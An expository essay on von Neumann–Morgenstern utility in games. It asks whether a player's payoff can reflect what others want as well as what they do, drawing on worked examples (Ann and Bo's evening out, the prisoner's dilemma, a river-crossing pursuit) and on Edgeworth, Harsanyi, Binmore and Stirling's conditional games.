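# Responding to Others' Actions or to Their Preferences: Von Neumann–Morgenstern Utility in Games

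## What is the difference between responding to actions and responding to preferences?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each person depends on what several people do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944. In its standard models, a person comes to the game with settled wants, forms some expectation of what the others will do, and picks the action that serves her wants best. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) describe these wants as "well-defined exogenous objectives". "Exogenous" means that they come from outside the model, which doesn't explain how anyone came to have them.

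In the standard model, a player responds to what others do, but in ordinary life people also seem to respond to what others want. A man enjoys a concert less once he realises that his friend is bored, and a new employee may end up wanting what her manager wants. Theorists disagree about whether the model already covers such cases or needs an addition.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference ordering ranks options from best to worst, possibly with ties. For example, Ann might rank the opera above a film and a film above staying at home. A utility function represents this ranking by giving higher numbers to better options. Economists call the function ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, so any numbers that preserve the order will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* represents the same ranking of three bundles once as 3, 2 and 1 and once as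 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000.

When chance is involved, knowing how a person ranks the outcomes is not always enough to determine what she should choose. Suppose Ann can either see the film for certain or toss a coin between the opera and an evening at home. Her ranking does not settle which she should take, because that depends on how much better she finds the opera. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability.

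Suppose the opera has a utility of 3, the film 2 and home 0. The coin toss between the opera and home has an expected utility of 1.5, so Ann takes the film. If the chance of the opera rises to two in three, the lottery's expected utility is 2, the same as the film's, which means she is indifferent between them. Multiplying all three numbers by ten and adding five gives 35, 25 and 5, and the two-in-three lottery still equals the film, at 25. Any positive affine transformation (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant) leaves Ann's preferences unchanged. Squaring the original numbers gives 9, 4 and 0, which keeps the order of the outcomes but changes her preferences over lotteries, because the same lottery now has an expected utility of 6 against the film's 4.

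Many economists follow Paul Samuelson, who redefined utility in the 1930s, and use the word to mean only whatever a person's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable. Utility in this sense doesn't imply pleasure or selfishness, so a saint and a miser can both have utility functions.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In *Strategic and extensive games*, Osborne (2005) describes a game by its players, the actions available to each, and each player's preferences over action profiles. An action profile lists one action for each player and determines the outcome of the game. When chance matters, a payoff function replaces the simple ranking of profiles and gives the player's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for each one. Because players rank whole profiles and not just their own actions, they can care about what others do. Osborne points out that a game would otherwise reduce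 to a separate decision problem for each player. In the simplest games, each player commits to an action before learning what the others have chosen.

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected utility, given what she expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. John Nash introduced the idea, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players can choose at random among their actions.

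The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects can each stay quiet or inform on the other. Each gets 3 for informing on a partner who stays quiet, 2 if both stay quiet, 1 if both inform, and 0 for staying quiet while the partner informs. Informing is the best response to a quiet partner (3 against 2) and also to a partner who informs (1 against 0). So the only equilibrium is for both to inform, although both would prefer the outcome where both stay quiet.

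### Two questions about Ann and Bo

A payoff function specifies how other players' actions affect what a player gets, which is different from how other players' preferences affect what that player wants. Stirling and Tummolini distinguish the two in *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making*. They describe groups in which everyone's choices together produce an outcome that affects each member's welfare, and in which one member's preferences over outcomes can also respond to another's preferences. They consider the effect of choices on welfare the usual subject of game theory, and they hold that the standard theory does not explicitly model how preferences influence other preferences.

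To see the difference, suppose Ann and Bo each choose between the opera and a film. Ann gets 0 if they go to different places and 2 if both see the film. If both go to the opera, her payoff depends on Bo's preferences. She gets 3 if he prefers the opera and 1 if he prefers the film. Whatever Ann prefers, Bo gets 2 if they are together at his favourite, 1 if they are together at the other place, and 0 if they are apart.

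Here are the payoffs when Bo likes opera best, with Ann's number first in each cell:

| | Bo: opera | Bo: film |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: opera | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: film | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

And here they are when Bo would rather see the film:

| | Bo: opera | Bo: film |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: opera | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: film | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Taken alone, each table is an ordinary game with the same two equilibria without randomising. In one, Ann and Bo both go to the opera, and in the other, they both go to the film. They both prefer to meet at the opera in the table for the opera-loving Bo, and at the film in the other table.

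A single payoff function for Ann cannot cover both tables if its only input is the action profile. A function gives one output for each input, so it must assign (opera, opera) one value. But Ann values (opera, opera) differently in the two tables, even though both people act the same way in each.

Ann's preferences differ between the two tables, since she ranks the shared opera above the shared film in the first and below it in the second. No rescaling can remove this difference, because a positive affine transformation never reverses a ranking. For example, multiplying all her numbers in the second table by three preserves their meaning and gives (opera, opera) the value 3 in both tables, but (film, film) then has the value 2 in the first table and 6 in the second.

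If Ann is sure of Bo's action, his preferences don't change what she does. Her best response to the opera is the opera, and her best response to the film is the film. His preferences can affect her choice when she is unsure what he will do. Let *q* be the probability that he goes to the opera. If Bo prefers the opera, Ann's expected utility is 3*q* from the opera and 2(1 − *q*) from the film, so she should choose the opera when *q* is above 2/5. If Bo prefers the film, her expected utility from the opera is only *q*, so she should choose it only when *q* is above 2/3. At *q* = 1/2, she should therefore choose the opera if he prefers the opera and the film if he prefers the film, even though she expects the same behaviour from him in both cases.

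### Prediction, concern and influence

Bo's preferences can matter to Ann in three different ways, and much of the argument about the standard model comes from failing to distinguish them.

Bo's preferences can help Ann predict what he will do. To isolate this effect, suppose Ann has no sympathy for Bo. She gets 3 from a shared opera, 2 from a shared film and 0 from going alone, whatever his tastes. She believes that Bo will go to the opera with probability 4/5 if he loves opera and 1/5 if he loves film, and that otherwise he will go to the film. If he loves opera, her expected utility is 2.4 from the opera and 0.4 from the film. If he loves film, it is 0.6 from the opera and 1.6 from the film. She therefore chooses whichever he prefers, but only because his tastes are evidence of where he will go, so she wouldn't need to know them if she could see his ticket.

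Standard game theory contains a good deal of prediction of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares kicking a rock down a hill, which requires knowing about the rock's mass and the slope of the ground, with kicking a person down the hill, which calls for thinking about what that person will do to stop it. Osborne gives a clearer example by altering the prisoner's dilemma. One suspect now likes mutual silence best, with a payoff of 3, and gets only 2 for informing on a quiet partner, while her partner's payoffs are unchanged. Her best action now depends on his, since she should stay quiet if he does and inform if he informs. She sees from his payoffs that informing is better for him whatever she does, so she expects him to inform and informs too. She can predict his action only from his preferences, but she is responding to the action. Nash had already remarked that finding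 one player's inferior strategies may make it possible to eliminate strategies for another.

The reasoning can involve more steps. In another of Osborne's variants, one player must work out what the other believes about her own rationality before she can predict his action. Such reasoning goes through the players' preferences and beliefs, but it still ends with an expected action.

Ann can also care about Bo's preferences themselves. This is concern, and it is the natural way to read her original numbers. Her favorite evening is the opera with Bo if he loves it, followed by the film with Bo, the opera with Bo if he would rather be elsewhere, and lastly an evening apart. She had this ranking before she knew anything about his tastes. Learning them tells her which of these evenings are possible but doesn't change her ranking.

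Researchers disagree about whether the standard model can represent concern for others. John Harsanyi, a founder of modern game theory, maintained that the payoffs already include all of the players' values and objectives, so each player's only interest within the game is to maximise her own payoff. On that view, Ann's payoffs must already include any kindness she has towards Bo. Stirling and Felin (2013), in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, quote Harsanyi's claim and dispute it. They think that a player who has to express social interests as individual ones can only simulate the interests of others, and they warn of paradoxes such as having "purely selfish reasons for acting unselfishly".

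That paradox is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on an everyday sense of "own interest" that has long since ceased to be part of the technical notion of utility. If Ann's utility rises with Bo's enjoyment, maximising it is not a selfish act. The remaining problem is how to represent her concern for Bo, since a table whose cells list only actions has no place for it. A defender of the standard model has to describe the outcomes in more detail, or let the payoff function depend on Bo's tastes as well as the actions, as game theorists do when players are uncertain about one another.

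The remaining possibility is influence, in which Bo's preferences shape what Ann comes to want. Ann has no ranking of opera and film until she supposes something about Bo's, which differs from starting with a ranking that already takes his enjoyment into account. In *Conditional Game Theory*, Stirling describes such an agent as "in a state of suspense" about its own preferences. He calls a preference categorical if it is complete before play starts and doesn't depend on anyone else's, and conditional if the agent can state it only after supposing what another agent wants.

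Stirling and Felin illustrate the contrast with a manager and an employee who each have two actions, which gives four possible joint outcomes. The manager ranks the four outcomes unconditionally, while the employee has a separate ranking for each outcome that the manager might most want. He can write down all four rankings without knowing which outcome she favours. He conditions on what she wants them both to do, which may not be what happens, so his rankings do not forecast her behaviour.

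Ann's two tables are consistent with both influence and concern, but the two readings differ in whether her numbers can be compared across the tables. If Ann is moved by concern, her 3 and her 1 for the shared opera are on a single scale, and she should be pleased to hear that Bo likes opera. If she is under influence, the 3 belongs to one ranking and the 1 to another. We can still say that she prefers opera to film given one taste of Bo's and film to opera given the other. But it need not make sense to say that she is better off with an opera-loving Bo, because nothing so far has put the two rankings on a common scale. Watching her would not help much either, because if she goes to the opera with an opera-loving Bo, she may be predicting him, pleasing him, or wanting what he wants.

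Ross, Stirling and Tummolini (2024), in *Modeling norm-governed communities with conditional games*, draw a similar distinction using two terms from psychology and philosophy. "Mindreading" is working out what other people believe and want. "Mindshaping", a term they take from Tadeusz Zawidzki, is bringing one another's beliefs and preferences into line, as when a child learns a community's norms or a newcomer settles into a firm. They grant that a weak sort of conditionality is present throughout game theory, since whether an action is a best reply depends on what the other players will probably choose. But standard models identify players by their preferences, so a process that changes preferences does not fit easily into them. Ross and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as economic models of how preferences pass from one generation to the next.

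The orthodox answer is that influence may well be real but happens too early to affect the analysis. If Bo has shaped Ann's wants, she still has definite wants by the time she chooses, and the analysis can begin there. Milton Friedman, in a passage Stirling quotes, wrote that "the economist has little to say about the formation of wants" and left the subject to psychologists. This division of labour is reasonable for studying people who already have wants, but it suits Stirling less well because he is an electrical engineer who works on the design of artificial agents that have to work together. Such agents have no wants until a designer supplies them, so the designer also has to specify how one agent's wants depend on another's, if they do.

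## Why do other people enter a von Neumann–Morgenstern payoff only through their actions?

The utility theorem of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, concerns one person choosing among lotteries, and it would hold even for someone who lived alone. Other people come in only when a theorist uses the theorem to build a game and has to decide what the lotteries range over. Game theorists usually choose action profiles. That choice, far more than the theorem, explains why Ann's payoff function takes Bo's actions as an input but not his preferences.

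### The four axioms and the theorem

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that people weigh risky ventures by their expected utility. According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, the 1944 theory has the same form as Bernoulli's but a somewhat different interpretation. Its main contribution was to try to derive the expected utility hypothesis from a person's preferences among lotteries. The derivation starts with a set of outcomes, X, and the lotteries over them, and places four conditions on preferences.

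Completeness means that Ann can compare any two lotteries: she prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she finds lottery L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, she also finds L at least as good as N. Continuity means that if she prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between M for certain and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. This rules out an outcome so terrible that she would refuse any risk of it, however small, whatever she stood to gain.

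Independence concerns mixtures. If Ann prefers L to M, she must also prefer a gamble between L and N to a gamble between M and N, provided that N has the same probability (less than 1) in both. Suppose she prefers the film to a coin toss between the opera and an evening at home. Somebody now offers her a choice of two tickets. Each gives an even chance of a concert; failing that, one gives the film and the other gives the coin toss. Independence requires her to take the ticket with the film, since the concert is equally likely either way. (The 1944 book arranges its axioms differently from modern textbooks and never states independence on its own.)

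If Ann's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome *x* a number, such that she finds L at least as good as M exactly when

Σ L(*x*) *u*(*x*) ≥ Σ M(*x*) *u*(*x*).

Here L(*x*) and M(*x*) are the probabilities of outcome *x* under the two lotteries, and the sums run over all outcomes. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010) calls the result an interval scale. Thermometers use the same kind of scale. The zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary, but one rise in temperature can still be twice as large as another.

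Ann's payoffs come from her preferences over gambles among her four possible evenings. Give the best evening, the opera with an opera-loving Bo, a utility of 1 and the worst, an evening apart, a utility of 0. Suppose Ann is indifferent between the film with Bo for certain and a gamble with a two-in-three chance of the best evening and a one-in-three chance of the worst. The film with Bo then has a utility of 2/3. If the corresponding chance for the opera with a reluctant Bo is one in three, its utility is 1/3. Multiplying all four utilities by three gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, the numbers in Ann's original payoff tables. Ratios between these numbers have no meaning, so a 2 for the film and a 1 for the opera with a reluctant Bo don't make the film twice as good. Adding five to every number would represent the same preferences but turn 2 and 1 into 7 and 6. The steps between neighbouring evenings,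 however, are equal on every permissible scale.

The same procedure contains most of the proof. By continuity, every outcome is equivalent to some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. By independence, we can replace the outcome with that gamble in any larger lottery. For example, a lottery might give Ann a 1/2 chance of the film with Bo, a 1/4 chance of the reluctant opera and a 1/4 chance of an evening apart. After the replacements, only the best and worst evenings remain. The chance of the best is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12, which is Ann's expected utility from the lottery. She must therefore rank it above the reluctant opera (4/12) and below the film with Bo (8/12).

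Many economists in the 1940s doubted that anyone could put numbers on utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered sceptics about measurement in economics by pointing to the history of heat, where precise measurement came after the mathematical theory and because of it. They also considered utility and preference no less scientific than force, mass and charge.

### What the axioms leave open

No axiom restricts what can belong to X. Two of Ann's four evenings differ only in what Bo wants, and the calibration went through without difficulty. X could also contain Bo's motives, his satisfaction or how he reached his decision. Ann only needs to rank lotteries over such things, but completeness makes this demanding because she has to compare gambles that nobody could offer her, such as one in which a coin toss settles Bo's taste in music.

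The axioms also leave open whether Ann's preferences depend on Bo's. If they do, her actual ranking and the one she would have if Bo's preferences were different can each satisfy all four axioms, and the theorem applies to each separately. This dependence is therefore consistent with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory, so Stirling's criticism of categorical preferences must apply to something that game theorists add to the theory.

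Independence does, however, conflict with a concern for fairness in how an outcome is chosen. The economist Mark Machina describes a mother with a single treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one of them. This preference violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good outcomes to be as good as either. The usual solution is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that the son's getting the treat after a fair toss differs from his getting it because his mother chose him. This works, but if theorists may redescribe the outcomes after every apparent violation, no choice can count as evidence against the axioms.

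### Crusoe and the trader

Von Neumann and Morgenstern call their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic." Before they turn to several people, they simplify by assuming that everyone in the economy aims at money, which they treat as identical with whatever satisfaction each person desires. A trader who wants only money has no reason to care about what other traders want, except as a clue to what they will do.

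They then compare Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with a participant in an exchange economy. Crusoe alone decides how to use his resources to meet his wants. The weather may affect his harvest, but he can estimate its probabilities and maximise the expected result. He faces an ordinary maximum problem, which is easy to understand even though the calculation may be hard.

A trader wants the best result he can get, but that result depends on other people's actions as well as his own. He and everyone he trades with are each trying to maximise a function without controlling all of its variables. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conclude that he faces a mixture of several conflicting maximum problems rather than a true maximum problem, and classical mathematics had no treatment for such a mixture.

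Crusoe chooses *x* to maximise *f*(*x*, *w*), where *w* is the weather. The trader chooses *x* to maximise *f*(*x*, *y*), where somebody else chooses *y* to maximise a different function, *g*(*x*, *y*). Each man controls only *x*, but the trader cannot rely on statistics as Crusoe can with the weather, because the person who chooses *y* is also reasoning, partly about him. The trader has to think about *g* to form a sensible view of *y*, but *g* does not enter *f*, which depends only on *x* and *y*.

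Economists had managed without such a theory largely by studying markets where the problem hardly arises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a firm under perfect competition can treat its rivals as passive parts of its surroundings, and a monopolist can do much the same with customers who are too small to bargain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book was also meant for cases such as duopoly, where two sellers have to take each other into account.

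### Where the opponent's utility appears

A worked example makes the separation between *f* and *g* exact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while a pursuer with a gun waits on the far side. Two bridges are enough here, a safe one and one beneath a cliff from which rocks fall. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the rocks kill half of those who cross, instead of the encyclopedia's one in ten. If the pursuer is waiting at the bridge he takes, she shoots him.

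The fugitive's utility is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies. The pursuer's is 1 if he dies, whatever the cause, and 0 if he lives. Averaging over the rocks gives these payoffs, with the fugitive's first:

| | Pursuer: safe bridge | Pursuer: rocky bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Fugitive: safe bridge | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Fugitive: rocky bridge | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that she waits at the safe bridge. The fugitive's expected utility is 1 − *q* if he takes the safe bridge and *q*/2 if he takes the rocky one, so the safe bridge is his best response whenever *q* is below 2/3. This calculation uses his payoffs and *q* but not her payoffs, and it is the same whether *q* comes from her reasoning, a spy's report or her habit of tossing a die.

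In general, if Ann expects Bo to choose each of his actions *b* with probability *q*(*b*), her expected utility from an action *a* is

Σ *q*(*b*) *u*<sub>Ann</sub>(*a*, *b*),

with the sum running over Bo's actions. Her best response maximises this sum, and *u*<sub>Bo</sub> is not in it.

Bo's utility *u*<sub>Bo</sub> matters again when we look for an equilibrium, because *q* must then give positive probability only to actions that are best responses to Ann. In the river game, let *p* be the probability that the fugitive takes the safe bridge. The pursuer expects *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 from waiting there and 1 − *p* from waiting at the rocky bridge. In equilibrium, both randomise. She is willing to do so only if her two expected payoffs are equal, which requires *p* = 1/3. He is willing to do so only if she guards the safe bridge with probability *q* = 2/3.

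If the pursuer instead wants to shoot the fugitive herself, she gets nothing when the rocks kill him. She then expects *p* from waiting at the safe bridge and 1 − *p* from waiting at the rocky one, so she will randomise only if *p* = 1/2. The fugitive's payoffs and best-response formula do not change, and neither does her equilibrium probability of 2/3. But he now takes the safe bridge half the time in equilibrium, instead of a third, because her preferences have changed.

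### The assumptions behind the action-based form

Getting from the axioms to a payoff function of this kind takes several further assumptions, and most of them belong to the game model.

The most important assumption is that the action profile determines everything a player cares about. The axioms don't require this, since X can contain anything. The assumption is harmless when traders care only about money and their trades determine who gets how much. It is also harmless when Ann knows that Bo loves opera, because she can use the table for an opera-loving Bo and ignore the other. It fails when his tastes could vary and she cares about them, as in her two tables.

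Game theorists also assume that each player's preferences are complete and stay fixed during play. The axioms include completeness but not fixity, because they describe a person's preferences at one time and leave open what might change them. Kenneth Arrow, whom Stirling and Felin quote as a representative of the standard view, assumed that each individual has "a definite ordering of all conceivable social states", by whatever standards that individual thinks relevant. This is a strong assumption about completeness and fixity, but it hardly limits what a person may care about, since a social state can include how other people fare and whether they are content. Someone could therefore accept Arrow's statement and still reject the idea that outcomes are just action profiles.

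Friedman leaves the formation of wants to psychologists, which gives economists a reason to take preferences as fixed and only "trace the consequences of any given set of wants". Stirling and Felin compare this with an "hourglass" method, which they credit to Slatkin, in which the modeller strips a problem down to its mathematical core, solves it, and then restores the context to interpret the answer. Friedman's advice is about how to divide up research. It gives no reason to think that wants stay fixed while people interact, and it will mislead an economist whenever the interaction changes them.

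The remaining assumption is Harsanyi's, that each player maximises only her own expected payoff, which already includes everything she values. The theorem supports part of this assumption. If Ann chooses the lottery she prefers, she maximises her expected utility, because that is how the utilities were constructed. But the theorem's lotteries come with stated probabilities, while in a game Ann has to estimate for herself what Bo will do. Leonard Savage later gave axioms under which a person acts as if she had such estimates. Treating Bo's choice as an uncertain event also presupposes that Ann asks "What should I do, given what he will probably do?" She could instead ask what the two of them should do together and then play her part, and the four axioms don't determine which question she should ask.

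Arrow thought that individual rationality depended on its surroundings. In another passage that Stirling and Felin quote, he says its usefulness depends on equilibrium, competition and complete markets. Where these fail, he writes, "perceptions of others and, in particular, their rationality become part of one's own rationality". Stirling and Felin use the passage against Friedman's division of labour, and it shows that context can affect what it is rational for a person to do. But it gives less support to their view of preferences, because the fugitive's perception of his pursuer's rationality is part of his own rationality in this sense, even though his preferences are as fixed as anyone's.

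### What the action-based form makes possible

Fixed payoffs over action profiles make possible a general proof that equilibria exist. Without randomising, the river game has no equilibrium, because whichever bridges the two players choose, one of them would have done better at the other bridge. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise. His proof relies on expected utility being a weighted average, a property that comes from the independence axiom. If two actions are both best responses, so is every random mixture of them, and a small change in the opponent's probabilities makes only a small change in a player's expected utility. Given these two facts, a fixed-point theorem ensures that in at least one combination of random choices, each player's choice is a best response to the other's. Some theories with richer payoffs also have existence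 theorems, but they need extra conditions that an ordinary finite game meets automatically.

The form also prevents a regress of preferences about preferences. If Ann's preferences depend on Bo's, and Bo's depend on Ann's, it isn't obvious that either has definite preferences. Stirling and Felin face this problem in their own theory, where one player's influence on another can return to the first, and they avoid it by requiring influence to flow in only one direction. The problem cannot arise when payoffs are fixed. A regress of expectations remains, as when the fugitive reasons that his pursuer will expect him to avoid the bridge where she expects him. The concept of equilibrium deals with that regress, because an equilibrium is a pair of choices that still make sense after each player has anticipated the other.

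Another benefit is that nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. If we multiply all of the pursuer's payoffs by a thousand, the fugitive still takes the safe bridge a third of the time, because both sides of her indifference condition grow by the same factor. We don't need to know whether his death would please her more than it would hurt him, and we couldn't find out from the theorem. This benefit applies to the theory of best responses and Nash equilibrium. For their own theory of coalitions, in which players form alliances and divide the gains, von Neumann and Morgenstern needed a stronger assumption, that money can pass freely from one person to another and that its amount equals the amount of satisfaction it brings.

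Finally, payoffs are still connected to choice. Ann's payoff for seeing the film with Bo came from a gamble that she regarded as equally good, so an observer could in principle discover it by offering her gambles, without asking Bo anything. The game itself, however, doesn't offer her most of the choices that would reveal her payoffs. She can choose the opera or the film for herself, but she can't choose "we both go to the opera" over "we both see the film", because each outcome also depends on what Bo chooses. An observer who saw only her behaviour in the game would therefore have to infer her payoffs and her expectations together.

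### Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy

Economists did not adopt this form because nobody had thought of another. Francis Edgeworth had put one person's utility into another person's aim more than sixty years earlier, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He considered two people, X and Y, who are bargaining over an exchange. Let P be X's own utility from the exchange and Π be Y's. Edgeworth supposed that X, in a calm moment, might try to maximise

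P + λΠ,

where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". When λ is 0, X is a pure egoist. When it is 1, Y's happiness counts for as much as X's own, as utilitarian morality requires. Edgeworth thought that many people fall somewhere between the two. He also worked out what sympathy would do to bargaining. Among the exchanges that the parties cannot improve on for both of them at once, self-interest leaves a wide range, and growing sympathy on both sides narrows this range towards the exchange with the greatest total utility.

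Suppose one exchange gives X a utility of 6 and Y a utility of 2, while another gives X 5 and Y 6. An egoistic X prefers the first. A sympathetic X with λ = 1/2 adds half of Y's utility to X's own, which gives 7 for the first exchange and 8 for the second, and so prefers the second.

Edgeworth believed that pleasure was a quantity that could be compared between people, so a coefficient of one half had a definite meaning for him, but it has no meaning by itself on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. Dividing all of Y's utilities by ten leaves Y's preferences unchanged, but the two exchanges now score 6.1 and 5.3 for X, who switches back to the first. To preserve X's aim, we would have to raise λ from 1/2 to 5. X's preferences can still be definite, as choices among gambles would show, but we cannot state how sympathetic X is without fixing a unit for Y's utility.

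Edgeworth's formula also avoids the regress, because X's concern for Y covers only Y's own utility Π, not Y's other aims, which might include sympathy for X. Both P and Π depend only on the exchange, so P + λΠ does too. Once X knows Y's utilities, a game theorist can write 7 and 8 into the cells of an ordinary payoff table and analyze the game as usual. If X does not know them, the payoffs in the cells must also depend on which utilities Y has, an input that Harsanyi later provided with his games of incomplete information.

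## Can an ordinary payoff function already include concern for what others want?

An ordinary payoff table can represent Edgeworth's sympathetic bargainer once someone specifies the other party's utilities. Defenders of the standard model think such a table can represent every kind of concern for others. On their view, if Ann cares what Bo wants, her payoffs should already reflect it, and a table that leaves it out misrepresents her preferences.

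### The orthodox reply

Ken Binmore, an economist who has long defended this view, separates modelling a game from analysing it. Modelling means deciding what the players can do, what they know and what their payoffs are, and analysing means working out what they will choose with those payoffs held fixed. Lehtinen (2011) explains in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that theorists must therefore put every motive into the payoffs at the start and cannot add one during the analysis. Binmore applies this to the economist Amartya Sen's arguments about sympathy and commitment. Lehtinen rejects much of Binmore's account of payoffs, but he finds the requirement to fix motives at the start reasonable and points out that game theorists have always shared it.

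The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the demand. Suppose the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 measure only how well each prisoner fares, on a scale common to both. Let each prisoner's payoff be her own number plus λ times her partner's, as in Edgeworth's formula. If her partner stays quiet, staying quiet gives her 2 + 2λ and informing gives her 3. If her partner informs, staying quiet gives her 3λ and informing gives her 1 + λ. In both cases, staying quiet gives her the higher payoff once λ exceeds 1/2. But prisoners who care this much about each other are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because only the final payoffs determine which game they are playing.

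The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point and adds a dilemma in which one saint wants to feed the children of Calcutta and another the children of Bogota. An aid agency will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other saint does, each raises more for the children she wants to feed by naming her own city, so both do, and the agency gives the least.

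The orthodox reply doesn't assume that people are mostly selfish, either. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, and traces this to a time when everyone in a hunter-gatherer band was related. *Mutual support in games* describes a married couple, much like Ann and Bo, who each choose the other's favourite type of music. Both spouses are still maximising their own utilities, which are altruistic.

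### Substituting Bo's utility into Ann's

The formal argument takes one line. Suppose Ann's payoff depends on both actions and on Bo's utility *w*, so that it has the form *V*(*a*, *b*, *w*). If Bo's utility is a fixed and known function of the actions, then

*v*<sub>Ann</sub>(*a*, *b*) = *V*(*a*, *b*, *u*<sub>Bo</sub>(*a*, *b*))

depends only on *a* and *b*, which makes it an ordinary payoff function.

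Ann's numbers fit this form. Bo's payoffs stay as they were, while Ann gets 2*w* − 1 from a shared opera, 2 from a shared film and 0 from an evening apart. Only her opera payoff depends on *w*, because a bored companion spoils an opera for her but not a film. If Bo loves opera, he gets 2 from the shared opera, so *w* = 2 and Ann gets 3. If he loves film, *w* = 1 and Ann gets 1. These values reproduce her two original tables.

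The argument works for any *V*, as long as Bo's utility does not depend on Ann's. Ann could envy Bo, or care about him only up to a point, and she would still have one number per action profile.

But the finished table contains less information than *V* did. The unsympathetic Ann gets 3 from a shared opera and 2 from a shared film whatever Bo likes. When Bo loves opera, she and the sympathetic Ann have the same table, and so the same best responses and equilibria. If Bo's taste changes, the sympathetic Ann's payoff from a shared opera drops from 3 to 1 and she comes to prefer the film, while the unsympathetic Ann's payoffs don't change. Nobody could predict this difference from the original table, because infinitely many functions *V* produce that table.

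How much the loss matters depends on what the table is for. If Bo's tastes are settled, a theorist needs only the four numbers to predict one evening. But the theorist needs *V* to predict whether Ann will still choose the opera next year, after Bo has tired of it. Explaining why Ann chose it this year also requires *V*, since a love of opera and a wish to please Bo both fit the table. Including every motive in the payoffs doesn't help, because a payoff is a total and doesn't show its parts.

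### Putting Bo's type into the payoff

Harsanyi's theory of games with incomplete information (1967–68) can keep *V* in the game. Each player has a type, which includes what she privately knows about herself, such as her preferences. The other players assign probabilities to her possible types, and their payoffs can depend on her type as well as on everyone's actions.

Let Bo be an opera lover with probability *p* and a film lover otherwise. To begin with, suppose he has promised to come along wherever Ann decides to go. The shared opera is then worth

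3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

to her, and the shared film is worth 2, so she should pick the opera when *p* exceeds 1/2. The opera is worth 2.6 if *p* is 0.8 and only 1.6 if *p* is 0.3. The unsympathetic Ann picks the opera at every *p*. Because of Bo's promise, Ann has nothing to predict. She knows that he will follow her, and his preferences still affect where she should take him.

Without the promise, Ann also has to consider where he will be. Suppose he goes to the opera with probability *q*, whatever his type. She then expects *q*(1 + 2*p*) from the opera and 2(1 − *q*) from the film, so she should choose the opera when *q* is above 2/(3 + 2*p*). As before, this threshold is 2/5 when she is sure that he loves opera and 2/3 when she is sure that he prefers film. It is 1/2 when *p* = 1/2.

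If Bo's action depends on his type, his tastes matter to Ann both because they help her predict where he will go and because she cares about them, and the two reasons can be hard to separate. In the extreme case, Bo always goes to his favourite. Ann then meets only an opera-loving Bo at the opera, so her expected payoff is 3*p* there and 2(1 − *p*) at the film. The unsympathetic Ann has the same expected payoffs, so both versions of Ann choose the opera when *p* is above 2/5.

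An equilibrium must now specify an action for each of Bo's types. At every *p*, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to go to the opera, because either type of Bo would rather join Ann than sit alone. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to go to the film. The value of *p* affects which of these two equilibria Ann prefers. Nash's existence theorem still applies, since we can treat Bo's two types as separate players and let chance decide which of them Ann meets.

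Expected utility theory therefore allows Ann's payoffs to depend on what Bo wants. This requires a longer list of payoffs, one for every combination of actions and types. Economists have since used this approach to model altruism and spite.

The device requires more of Ann's preferences than two separate tables did. The average 1 + 2*p* makes sense only if her 3 and her 1 are on the same scale. When the tables were separate, multiplying the second by three changed nothing. With types, it makes the opera worth 3*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 and the film worth 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p*, so when Bo follows her, Ann should choose the opera only if *p* exceeds 3/4. She must therefore have definite preferences about gambles in which Bo's taste is uncertain. It is reasonable to expect such preferences if she is concerned for him. But if his preferences influence hers, so that she has a separate ranking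 for each of his tastes and nothing connects them, the average is undefined.

### Preferences that are hard to reveal by choice

We would have to offer Ann such gambles to discover her preferences about them, but nobody can offer her a Bo with different tastes. This is a particular problem for Binmore, because he treats payoffs as summaries of what people choose. In his account of the prisoner's dilemma, we ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen a certain action, and we give the larger payoff to whichever outcome he would pick. To apply this method to Ann, we would ask what she would do if she knew that Bo loved opera and had a ticket for it, and then ask the same about a film-loving Bo. We would never have her choose between the two Bos.

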